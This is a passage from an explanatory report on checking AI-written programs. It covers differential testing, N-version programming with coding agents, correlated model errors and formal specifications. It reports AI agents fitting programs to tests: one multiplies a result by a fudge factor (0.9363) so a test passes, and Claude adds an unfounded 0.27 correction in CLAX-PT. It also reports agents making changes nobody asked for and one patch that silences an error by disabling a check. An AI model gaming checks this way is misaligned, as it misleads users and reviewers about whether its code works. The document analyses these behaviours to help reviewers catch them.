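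More varied wording would not solve this problem when the agent misunderstands the domain. A reviewer could ask for the "smallest circle containing three points", the "tightest circle around three points" or the "least radius that covers all three". If the agent believes this circle must pass through all three points, it will write the same faulty program each time. Likewise, no faithful rewording of the shop's request will mention delivery, because the original doesn't.

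Changing the task may work better than rewording it. The reviewer could ask for the smallest circle containing any number of points, then run the new program on the original three. The agent usually can't use a circle through all the points, because four points rarely lie on one circle, so it would have to reconsider which points determine the smallest circle. If it gets that right, the new program will return a radius of 5 for (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), where the old one returns 13.

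## Comparing the code with a trusted reference

Metamorphic relations cannot detect some errors that affect every output in the same way, such as doubling the radius in every circle calculation. If a trusted program already does the same calculation, a reviewer can use it to get as many known answers as needed. In differential testing, the reviewer runs the new program and this reference implementation on the same inputs and examines every disagreement.

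McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used the method to test C compilers, which translate C programs into machine instructions. A computer could compile each randomly generated program with several compilers and compare the results, so nobody had to work out by hand what thousands of programs should print. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this for three years with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

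### Choosing the reference

The reference has to compute what the user asked for. A geometry library may offer one function for the smallest circle containing a set of points and another for the circle through three points. Comparing the three-point circle program with the smallest-circle function shows the error on almost any obtuse triangle. If the reviewer picks the other function, the results agree on every triangle because both programs make the same calculation.

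The reference should also be independent of the new program. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nguyen supervised Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Nguyen had every function tested against CLASS-PT, an established program for the same physics, and the final results agreed to within about 1%. But Claude had also read CLASS-PT's source code and matched numerical coefficients to it. The agreement is good evidence that Claude reproduced CLASS-PT's calculation, but weaker evidence that the physics is right, because Claude could have copied a mistake from CLASS-PT. The parity suite in spectroxide has a similar limit, since one agent wrote both versions.

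Even an established reference can be wrong. When McKeeman's team compared DIGITAL's compilers with others, most of the bugs they found were in the others. Yang and colleagues found that a version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated a five-line function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

### Generating valid inputs

McKeeman ranks inputs for a compiler on seven levels. The lowest is a random string of characters, which a compiler usually rejects before doing much work. At the third level, the input follows C's grammar, and at the fifth, most of the generated programs compile and run. Inputs at the highest level resemble real programs. Inputs for the shop's refund program could progress similarly, from random text to properly written dates, then dates in a possible sequence, and finally realistic purchases with discounts and late deliveries.

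Each input should also have only one right answer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 situations in which a program's behaviour is undefined and 52 in which the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Two correct compilers can give different results in these situations, so Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to avoid them. The refund program might have a similar problem with an item returned before its recorded delivery date. If the policy doesn't cover this case and the two programs disagree, that doesn't show that either is wrong, but the reviewer should ask the shop whether it ever happens.

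Restricting the inputs leaves some behavior untested. For example, the 2011 version of Csmith did not generate text strings or decimal numbers, so it could not find bugs in how compilers handled them.

### A C compiler written by agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 2026 Anthropic project that shows how much agents can do with a strong reference. Over two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

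While the agents had hundreds of separate tests, each could fix a different failure. Compiling the kernel was harder because it is one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on different files. Later, the agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

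At the end, the compiler still relied on GCC for part of Linux's start-up code on ordinary PCs, produced slow programs and could not build every project. New features often broke existing ones.

Regehr (2026), who helped to create Csmith, studied how often the compiler silently produced wrong programs. In an earlier test by other people, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar tool. Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had GCC and a second established compiler as references. After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more. By the earlier 3/n rule, the compiler probably fails on fewer than 0.0015% of programs of either kind. Regehr expects that more bugs remain in parts of C that these tools do not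 test.

Regehr thought most of the 11 bugs were the kind a person would make by writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely. For example, C has signed 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, and unsigned ones, which go up to about twice that. When dividing by a constant, Claude's compiler treated many unsigned numbers as if they fit in the signed range. This assumption is true for the small numbers people usually put in tests, just as the circle program's assumption is true for acute triangles.

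Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr gave it a program that shrinking had made invalid by introducing undefined behaviour. Codex tried to fix a bug that the shrunk program did not show, and Regehr noticed and discarded the work. Reviewers should therefore check that an input is still valid after shrinking it.

### Setting the tolerance

Two correct numerical programs rarely agree to the last digit, so the reviewer has to decide how large a difference to accept. If a is the new program's result and b is the reference's, the two basic rules are

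|a − b| ≤ t (absolute tolerance)

|a − b| ≤ r × |b| (relative tolerance)

An absolute tolerance works poorly when results vary greatly in size. A tolerance of 1 watt may be sensible for a building that loses 10,000 watts of heat, but it would accept almost any answer for a pipe that loses 0.5 watts.

A relative tolerance causes false alarms when the reference value is close to zero. If a temperature normally varies between −20 and 20 degrees, a result of 0.002 instead of 0.001 is unimportant, although the relative error is 100%. Some of Nguyen's results crossed zero, so Nguyen divided the error by the largest value in the reference curve instead. Many testing tools avoid the problem by adding an absolute tolerance to the relative one.

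McKeeman's simpler method was to print only a few significant digits of each decimal number. This removes most rounding differences, but two nearly equal results can still round differently. For example, 2.4499 and 2.4501 become 2.4 and 2.5 when rounded to two digits. It is safer to calculate the difference between the unrounded results and compare it with the tolerance.

To choose the tolerance, a reviewer can rerun the reference with finer time steps or higher precision and see how much its results change. The tolerance should be larger than that change but smaller than the smallest effect that matters to the user. If no value satisfies both conditions, the reference is not accurate enough for the purpose.

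### Choosing what to compare

Comparing final outputs is usually fairest, because a correct program may reach them by a different method. Comparing intermediate quantities is more useful for finding the cause of an error, and it can also reveal two errors that cancel out in the final result. Nguyen documented 15 problems in CLAX-PT, and Claude fixed 10 of them without help, usually by comparing intermediate quantities with the reference until it found the first that differed.

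The comparison should cover the size of the results as well as their shape. Comparing the shapes of the curves did not reveal two of the other problems, one of which was an extra factor from a mistake with units. Nguyen noticed that the numbers were the wrong size.

It is also important to compare the programs under many different conditions. Suppose an agent writes a program for heat loss through a flat wall. The reference divides the temperature difference by the total resistance to heat flow, which consists of the wall's own resistance R plus 0.17 for the thin layers of air on its two surfaces:

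heat loss per square metre = temperature difference / (R + 0.17)

The agent's program leaves out the thermal resistance of the air. In the only test, R is 2.5 and the temperature difference is 20 degrees, so the program returns 8.00 watts instead of 7.49. The agent then multiplies the result by 0.9363, and the test passes.

| Wall's resistance R | Temperature difference | Reference | Agent's program | Error |
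|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 | 7.49 | 7.49 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0% |
| 5.0 | 20 | 3.87 | 3.75 | −3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 29.85 | 37.45 | +25% |

Changing the temperature doesn't expose the error because both programs' results change in proportion to it, so the reviewer has to change the wall. It is generally best to vary every input, first separately and then in combination, and to include values far from those the agent used during development. Claude made a similar adjustment in CLAX-PT, where a correction of 0.27 with no physical basis passed every reference test.

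### Judging a disagreement

A disagreement between the two programs does not show which is wrong, and sometimes both are right. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from QR factorisation, which writes a table of numbers as the product of two others, Q and R. Reversing the signs of the last column of Q and the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and (−3) × (−4). Both answers are valid, but the test rejected programs whose signs differed from those in the stored reference answer. A reviewer could avoid this false alarm by checking that the product of Q and R matches the original table and, separately, that Q and R have the required form.

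That problem came from SciCode, a benchmark that compares AI-written scientific programs with stored reference answers. Experts examined all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could make a correct solution fail. The scientific defects included 77 unspecified conventions, 33 wrong reference answers and 13 overly tight tolerances. In one case, the expected value was only rounding error. After the researchers corrected the problems, 12 AI models solved 84–98% of the steps, up from 45–60%. Only someone with specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics could recognise about 78% of the 192 defects, so a programmer alone would probably have blamed the models for most of these failures.

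Before investigating a disagreement, the reviewer can remove irrelevant differences such as timestamps and rerun both programs to see whether the result is stable. The reviewer then shrinks the input. McKeeman automatically reduced test programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often by running a compiler more than 10,000 times. A single bug usually produces many disagreements, so it helps to group those with the same apparent cause. The reviewer then checks each group against an outside source, as they would for a failed property.

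### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' patches

Differential testing can also compare an agent's patch with one written by a project's developers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this with a tool called PatchDiff. They studied three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agents had produced 877 plausible patches, with official success rates between 53.0% and 62.2%.

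PatchDiff looks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It first runs the project's existing tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It then selects up to 10 functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, an AI model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches and the surrounding code, analyzes how the patches differ, and writes 10 candidate test files. If a file does not distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail on both, the model can try twice to repair it so that it passes on the developers' version. PatchDiff then discards tests that examine other functions. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

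On average, PatchDiff flagged 29.6% of each agent's plausible patches. One flagged patch was for SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. In a certain mode, SymPy wrongly detected imaginary coordinates in ordinary points and rejected them. The agent's patch removed the reported error by turning off the check in that mode. PatchDiff generated a test that created a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version correctly rejected the point, but the agent's version accepted it.

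Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand:

| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke behaviour that already worked | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the problem | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unnecessary change in behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%). Half of the 22 also passed every other test the developers had written for the project. For two of the four correct patches, the developers' patch included a change unrelated to the problem, and for the other two, PatchDiff had used an invalid input.

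Most of the uncertain patches differed from the developers' patch in details that the problem description didn't specify. For example, saving certain figures in matplotlib, a plotting library, caused an error. The agent's patch fixed this by discarding the figure's link to its drawing surface, and the link was still missing when a user reloaded the figure. The developers' patch kept the drawing surface available. The description didn't specify what should happen after reloading, so either behaviour could be acceptable.

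Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, which raised the agents' reported success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate counts patches that failed the developers' other tests as wrong, but not the uncertain ones, so the true share is probably higher.

Stronger agents still produce many such patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the same benchmark at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote new tests to cover untested code and to catch realistic mistakes that it had planted in the developers' patches. These tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%) and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. The new tests for 53 of the 500 problems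 at first wrongly required details specific to the developers' patch, but the researchers corrected them before calculating the results.

The tests were much stricter than earlier ones, so the higher percentage does not mean that newer agents make more mistakes. The tests from UTBoost, the earlier attempt to strengthen this benchmark, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 18 models from 2025 and 2026, which solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They divided each successful patch into blocks of code and removed one block at a time. On average, about 11% of the blocks could each be removed without making any test fail. An AI model then wrote short programs to compare the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developers' patch.

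Of the 3,559 blocks compared this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour. In 35.5% of cases, the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably did something useful that the tests missed. In 44.6%, the developers' version behaved like the version without the block, which suggests that the agent changed something nobody asked for. The study doesn't estimate how many of these changes were harmful, but reviewers should look at them even when every test passes.

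### Working without a reference program

Users usually ask an agent for a program because no suitable one exists, so a reviewer won't have a developers' patch to compare it with. Published results, such as tables and graphs in scientific papers or worked examples from tax authorities, are often the best substitute. Baker and colleagues used published results to find the bremsstrahlung error in spectroxide. The reviewer first has to check that the units and definitions match. The number of printed digits limits the precision of the comparison, since a published value of 7.49 could stand for anything from 7.485 to 7.495. The reviewer should choose values from across the whole range and withhold some from the agent, so that it can't adjust the program to fit them all.

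Extreme cases can also provide known answers. For a wall with almost no resistance of its own, only the air layers slow the flow of heat, so with a temperature difference of 20 degrees the loss should approach 20/0.17, or about 118 watts per square metre. The agent's heat-loss program instead gives a result that grows without limit, so its formula is wrong. The reviewer should test values close to the extreme as well as the extreme itself, because the agent may have added a special case for the extreme, as in the repaired circle program.

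An older version of the program can serve as the reference for a new one. In *DiffTestGen*, Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026) had an AI model write tests for 463 changes to Python projects and found a difference in behaviour between the old and new versions for 78.2% of them. Many of these differences were intended, so the researchers combined their tool with another that compares each difference with the developer's description of the change. Together, the tools found bugs that the best existing methods had missed.

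This comparison is useful for checking a correction, although it can't show that the original program was right. When the shop's program starts counting the 30 days from delivery instead of from the order, its decision should change only for items returned more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of delivery. The reviewer can run both versions on last year's orders and investigate any other order whose result changes.

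## Comparing several independently written versions

If no trusted program exists, a reviewer can have agents write several programs from the same request and compare them with each other. Software engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Researchers proposed it in the late 1970s for critical systems, which would run all the versions at once and use the answer that most of them give. It remained rare because each new version cost about as much as the first. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so a reviewer can use them for testing even if only one will go into service.

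### How shared errors remove the benefit

Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a failure in one has no connection with a failure in another. A majority vote fails only if at least two versions fail, and the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, a single version fails on 10,000 inputs in a million and the vote fails on only 298.

Now suppose half of each version's failures come from a false belief that all three authors share. The versions then fail together on 5,000 inputs in a million, and the vote fails on about 5,075. Adding more versions can reduce only the extra 75. The other 5,000 are common-mode failures, in which separately written programs fail on the same input for the same reason.

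Even a weak connection matters. If two versions fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for AI models that check the same claims. If each of two versions fails on 1% of inputs, they fail together on 100 inputs in a million when the correlation ρ is zero, and on 1,090 when it is 0.1.

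Versions can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never communicate. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each author has an even chance of getting any hard input wrong, and nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 25 inputs in a million, but in this case they both fail on 2,500. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, credits this argument to a 1985 analysis by Eckhardt and Lee. Littlewood and Miller later showed that versions could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided their authors found different inputs hard.

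### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote the same program, which takes points from a simulated radar and uses 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a single set might have removed the same errors from all of them.

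They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software research blog Shape of Code, reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

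About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Counting joint failures can also understate how much the programmers' misunderstandings have in common. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision their programs used. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but these coincided on only eight inputs.

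The size of the effect may be unusual. Bishop points out that the launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition is hidden when another condition already decides the result. The same inputs can therefore reveal unrelated errors in several versions at once.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026). They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 returned a wrong answer.

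| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115.36 |

The overall comparison understates how closely the agents' errors matched. About 85 of the 115 expected coincidences come from the one version that failed 10,469 times. If the 17 Rust versions had failed independently, we would expect about 5 joint failures among them, but there were 419. There were also 419 among the Python versions and 419 among the Pascal versions.

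Most of the joint failures came from the mistake in the three-point circle program. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents used the circle through all three points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Codex was the exception, with no failures in any of its 11 accepted versions. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is plausible for two conditions about angles, where they found a real ambiguity. But "fit inside a circle" is clear, so the circle mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry.

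They then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very unreliable version. Without that version, a single version would average about 173, much closer to the average for a vote. Voting works well against a mistake that only one version contains, but it helped much less against the circle mistake.

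### Voting or examining every disagreement

The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others share a much smaller error. On that reading, the groups of three divide as follows:

| Versions in the group with the 419-input error | Number of groups | Result of the vote on those inputs | Do the versions disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | Right | No |
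| One | 7,830 | Right | Yes |
| Two | 4,590 | Wrong | Yes |
| Three | 816 | Wrong | No |

A vote returns the wrong answer in 5,406 groups, or 31%. In 4,590 of these, one version has the right answer but the other two outvote it. A reviewer who examined every disagreement instead of accepting the majority would have a chance to find the error in all 4,590. In the other 816 groups, 4.7% of the total, all three versions are wrong and the reviewer would see no disagreement to examine.

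Extra versions are therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for voting. If a reviewer picked versions at random from these 48, all of them would have the error 13.6% of the time with two versions, 4.7% with three and 0.5% with five. The reviewer would also need to run thousands of random tests to reveal a disagreement, because so few inputs trigger the error.

Voting can even make errors more likely. If a fraction s of all agents hold the same false belief, a majority of three randomly chosen agents will vote for it with probability 3s² − 2s³, which is higher than s when s is between one half and 1. For a belief that 60% of agents hold, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of a set of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least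 one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Older experiments with human programmers also suggest that examining disagreements finds more faults than relying on a majority vote. Bishop describes a test of nuclear reactor software in which any difference between three versions led to an analysis of all three, and this found 31 of 33 faults. In a study of the launch programs, a fault counted as found only if the majority outvoted the faulty version, and the researchers found 18 of 27. The two studies also used different programs and procedures, so requiring a majority may explain only part of the gap.

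Some working systems also act on disagreement between programs without deciding which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red.

When versions disagree, a reviewer has no safe default like a red signal and must find out which answer is right, using the same steps as for a disagreement with a reference program. If two versions give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) uses this fact to rank 16 models by how often two programs from the same model behave differently. The ranking agreed closely with one based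 on known right answers (a rank correlation of at least 0.92). But a model that always made the same mistake would look consistent, so the method is safer for comparing models than for approving a particular program.

### How similar the errors of different models are

The launch program is only one task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests.

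The researchers compared the number of failures each pair of programs shared with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests would share 0.8 failures on average by chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, 71.8% did.

Voting only slightly increased the share of problems solved completely, from 88% for a single program to 90% for three and 91% for five. The gain was less than half what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The best pair of models solved 97%, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, solved 98% alone.

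Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, programs had to work out which values in a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A reviewer who sees different wrong answers should therefore still check whether one false belief explains them all.

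The models in this study were mostly small or old, and it is unclear whether stronger models make more varied mistakes. In this study they did, partly because they avoided simple errors that several weaker models made. Studies of multiple-choice questions found the opposite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. The results may differ partly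 because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together does not show how often all of them do. Suppose three programs each fail on two of four inputs:

| | Program A fails on | Program B fails on | Program C fails on | All three fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
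| Second case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | None |

In both cases, each pair of programs fails together on exactly one input. In the first case, all the programs are wrong on input 1, so no vote or choice between them can give the right answer. In the second case, for each input, at least one program is right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems, or 7.9%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. On two sets of general questions, voting among three models was on average less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it.

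### What to vary between versions

Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the gain expected under independence a vote of three programs achieved when the programs came from the same source or from different ones:

| What varies | Same for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helps most, but different models can still make the same mistake about the domain. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of launch programs in which both programs had failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

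The models' accuracy matters as well as their variety. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A reviewer should therefore choose accurate models first, then prefer those from different companies.

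Using a different programming language may prevent some coding slips, but the geometry problem is the same in Pascal and Rust. Of the 146 pairs of launch programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 (55%) failed on identical inputs. Bishop likewise found little connection between the language and the faults that human teams shared. Changing the prompt's style has even less effect, because a reworded request leaves out the same facts as the original.

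There is better evidence for improving the specification than for writing several. In one reactor experiment that Bishop describes, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. More formal notations reduced gaps and ambiguities. The benefits of separate specifications were less certain, and they may accidentally describe different programs, which would cause false alarms.

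Comparing independently written versions can help reveal gaps in a specification. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the same reactor program, and all the faults that remained came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults affected only one version, because the teams had interpreted the specification differently, so comparing the versions exposed them.

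None of these experiments measured the effect of giving the authors different source documents. Littlewood and Miller's argument suggests that this could help, because authors with different information may find different inputs hard. For the shop's refund program, one agent could work from the written returns policy and another from a record of last year's refund decisions. The two versions would probably disagree about an item that arrived a week after the order. If both agents had only the shop's original sentence, they could easily both count from the order date, and comparing their versions would not reveal the misunderstanding.

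## Checking code against a written specification

If the shop writes down that the 30 days start on delivery, a reviewer can check any version of the refund program against that rule without waiting for two versions to disagree. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the title phrase for turning what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. They range from a few tests to a complete formal description:

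| Form | Example for the refund program | Cases the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | An item delivered on 8 March and returned on 5 April earns a refund | The cases tested |
| A contract checked as the program runs | If the item has a delivery date, the program grants a refund exactly when the return comes within 30 days of it | Every case the program meets in use |
| The same contract with a mathematical proof | As above | Every possible case |
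| A domain-specific language | The shop enters "30 days from delivery" in a restricted notation, and a tool generates the program | Every possible case, if the tool is correct |

Lahiri suggests starting with tests at the points where a model is most likely to misread the request, then moving to stronger forms of specification where the program must be more reliable.

Splitting a written requirement into parts helps when deriving tests from it. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) breaks a request into single behaviours that examples can confirm or refute, then writes tests for each one, emphasising boundary values. For example, "Customers can return items within 30 days of delivery and get back what they paid" becomes one requirement about the deadline and another about the refund amount. A reviewer can then trace each failed test to a requirement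 and see which requirements have no tests.

A contract consists of a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the output. The properties in property-based testing have the same logical form, but a property may describe only one feature of the right answer, while a complete postcondition rules out every wrong answer.

### A contract for the circle program

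The three-point circle program should return r, the radius of the smallest circle that contains the points p₁, p₂ and p₃. A complete postcondition needs two clauses:

1. There is a centre c for which |p₁ − c|, |p₂ − c| and |p₃ − c| are all at most r.
2. For every centre c, the largest of |p₁ − c|, |p₂ − c| and |p₃ − c| is at least r.

The first clause means that a circle of radius r can contain all the points, and the second means that no smaller circle can. Only one value of r satisfies both. For (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the faulty program's answer of 13 satisfies the first clause but breaks the second.

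Small changes to this contract make it useless against the error:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The points don't lie on a line | Both clauses | Fails for obtuse triangles | Passes |
| The points don't lie on a line | First clause only | Passes | Passes |
| The points don't lie on a line | A circle of radius r passes through all three points | Passes | Fails for obtuse triangles |
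| The triangle is acute | Both clauses | Passes | Passes |

The contract in the second row is too weak. The one in the third row contains the same false assumption as the program. In the last row, the postcondition is perfect, but the precondition excludes every triangle that would expose the error.

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how easily a reviewer could miss a bad precondition. They deliberately wrote a contract whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so any program would satisfy it. Its postcondition still scored 100% on both measures, accepting every correct output and rejecting every wrong one in their tests. They didn't measure how often AI models write such contracts.

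### What a proof establishes

A tool such as Frama-C, which checks C programs, tries to prove that a program satisfies its contract by working backwards from the postcondition. For each line of code, it calculates what must be true before the line runs for the required condition to hold afterwards. It then passes these conditions to an automatic solver, which tries to derive them from the precondition. A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. If the solver succeeds, the proof covers every input that meets the precondition, whereas tests of the circle program's second clause can try only some of the infinitely many centres.

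A program may be correct even if the solver fails to prove it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that counts the cells in a rhombus of order n. A first-order rhombus is one square cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape. A correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5 and 13 for the first three orders. Given both the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the requirement does. The solver could not prove that the formula matches this definition, because the proof needs mathematical induction.

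Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1", and the solver proved it immediately. But that proof shows only that the program calculates the formula in its code. A tool could just as easily prove that the circle program returns abc/(4A).

Even with a proof, somebody still has to judge whether the specification matches what the user meant. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the tool checks the code only against the specification, S. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. A computer can't test whether a program belongs to that set, because only the user knows it, and the user may be unable to read the program. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) likewise accepts that any method of translating a text into formulas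 has to rely on some judgement that the formula captures the text.

Experts also make mistakes when they write specifications. Nair and colleagues found one in a benchmark's reference specification for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. The specification apparently should have had two cases: if a is 0, the area is 0; otherwise, twice the area divided by a equals h. But its brackets put both conditions under "if a is 0", so it doesn't restrict the answer for any other base. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts 999 as well as the correct answer, 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification for the same problem correctly required the area to be ah/2.

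Lahiri describes a similar case in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required the result to include every common item.

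### Simulations that solve the wrong equations

In most programs, the domain model is buried in the calculations. In some specialised languages, though, a tool can read it directly from the code. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, did this for MOOSE, a widely used open-source platform for simulating heat, fluids, stress and other physical processes. Someone who wants a simulation writes an input file that lists the parts of the problem, and each part adds a known term or condition to the equations. For heat in a wall, the parts include:

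| Part of the input file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| HeatConduction | Heat flows through the wall |
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | The wall stores heat as it warms |
| HeatSource | Something inside the wall produces heat |
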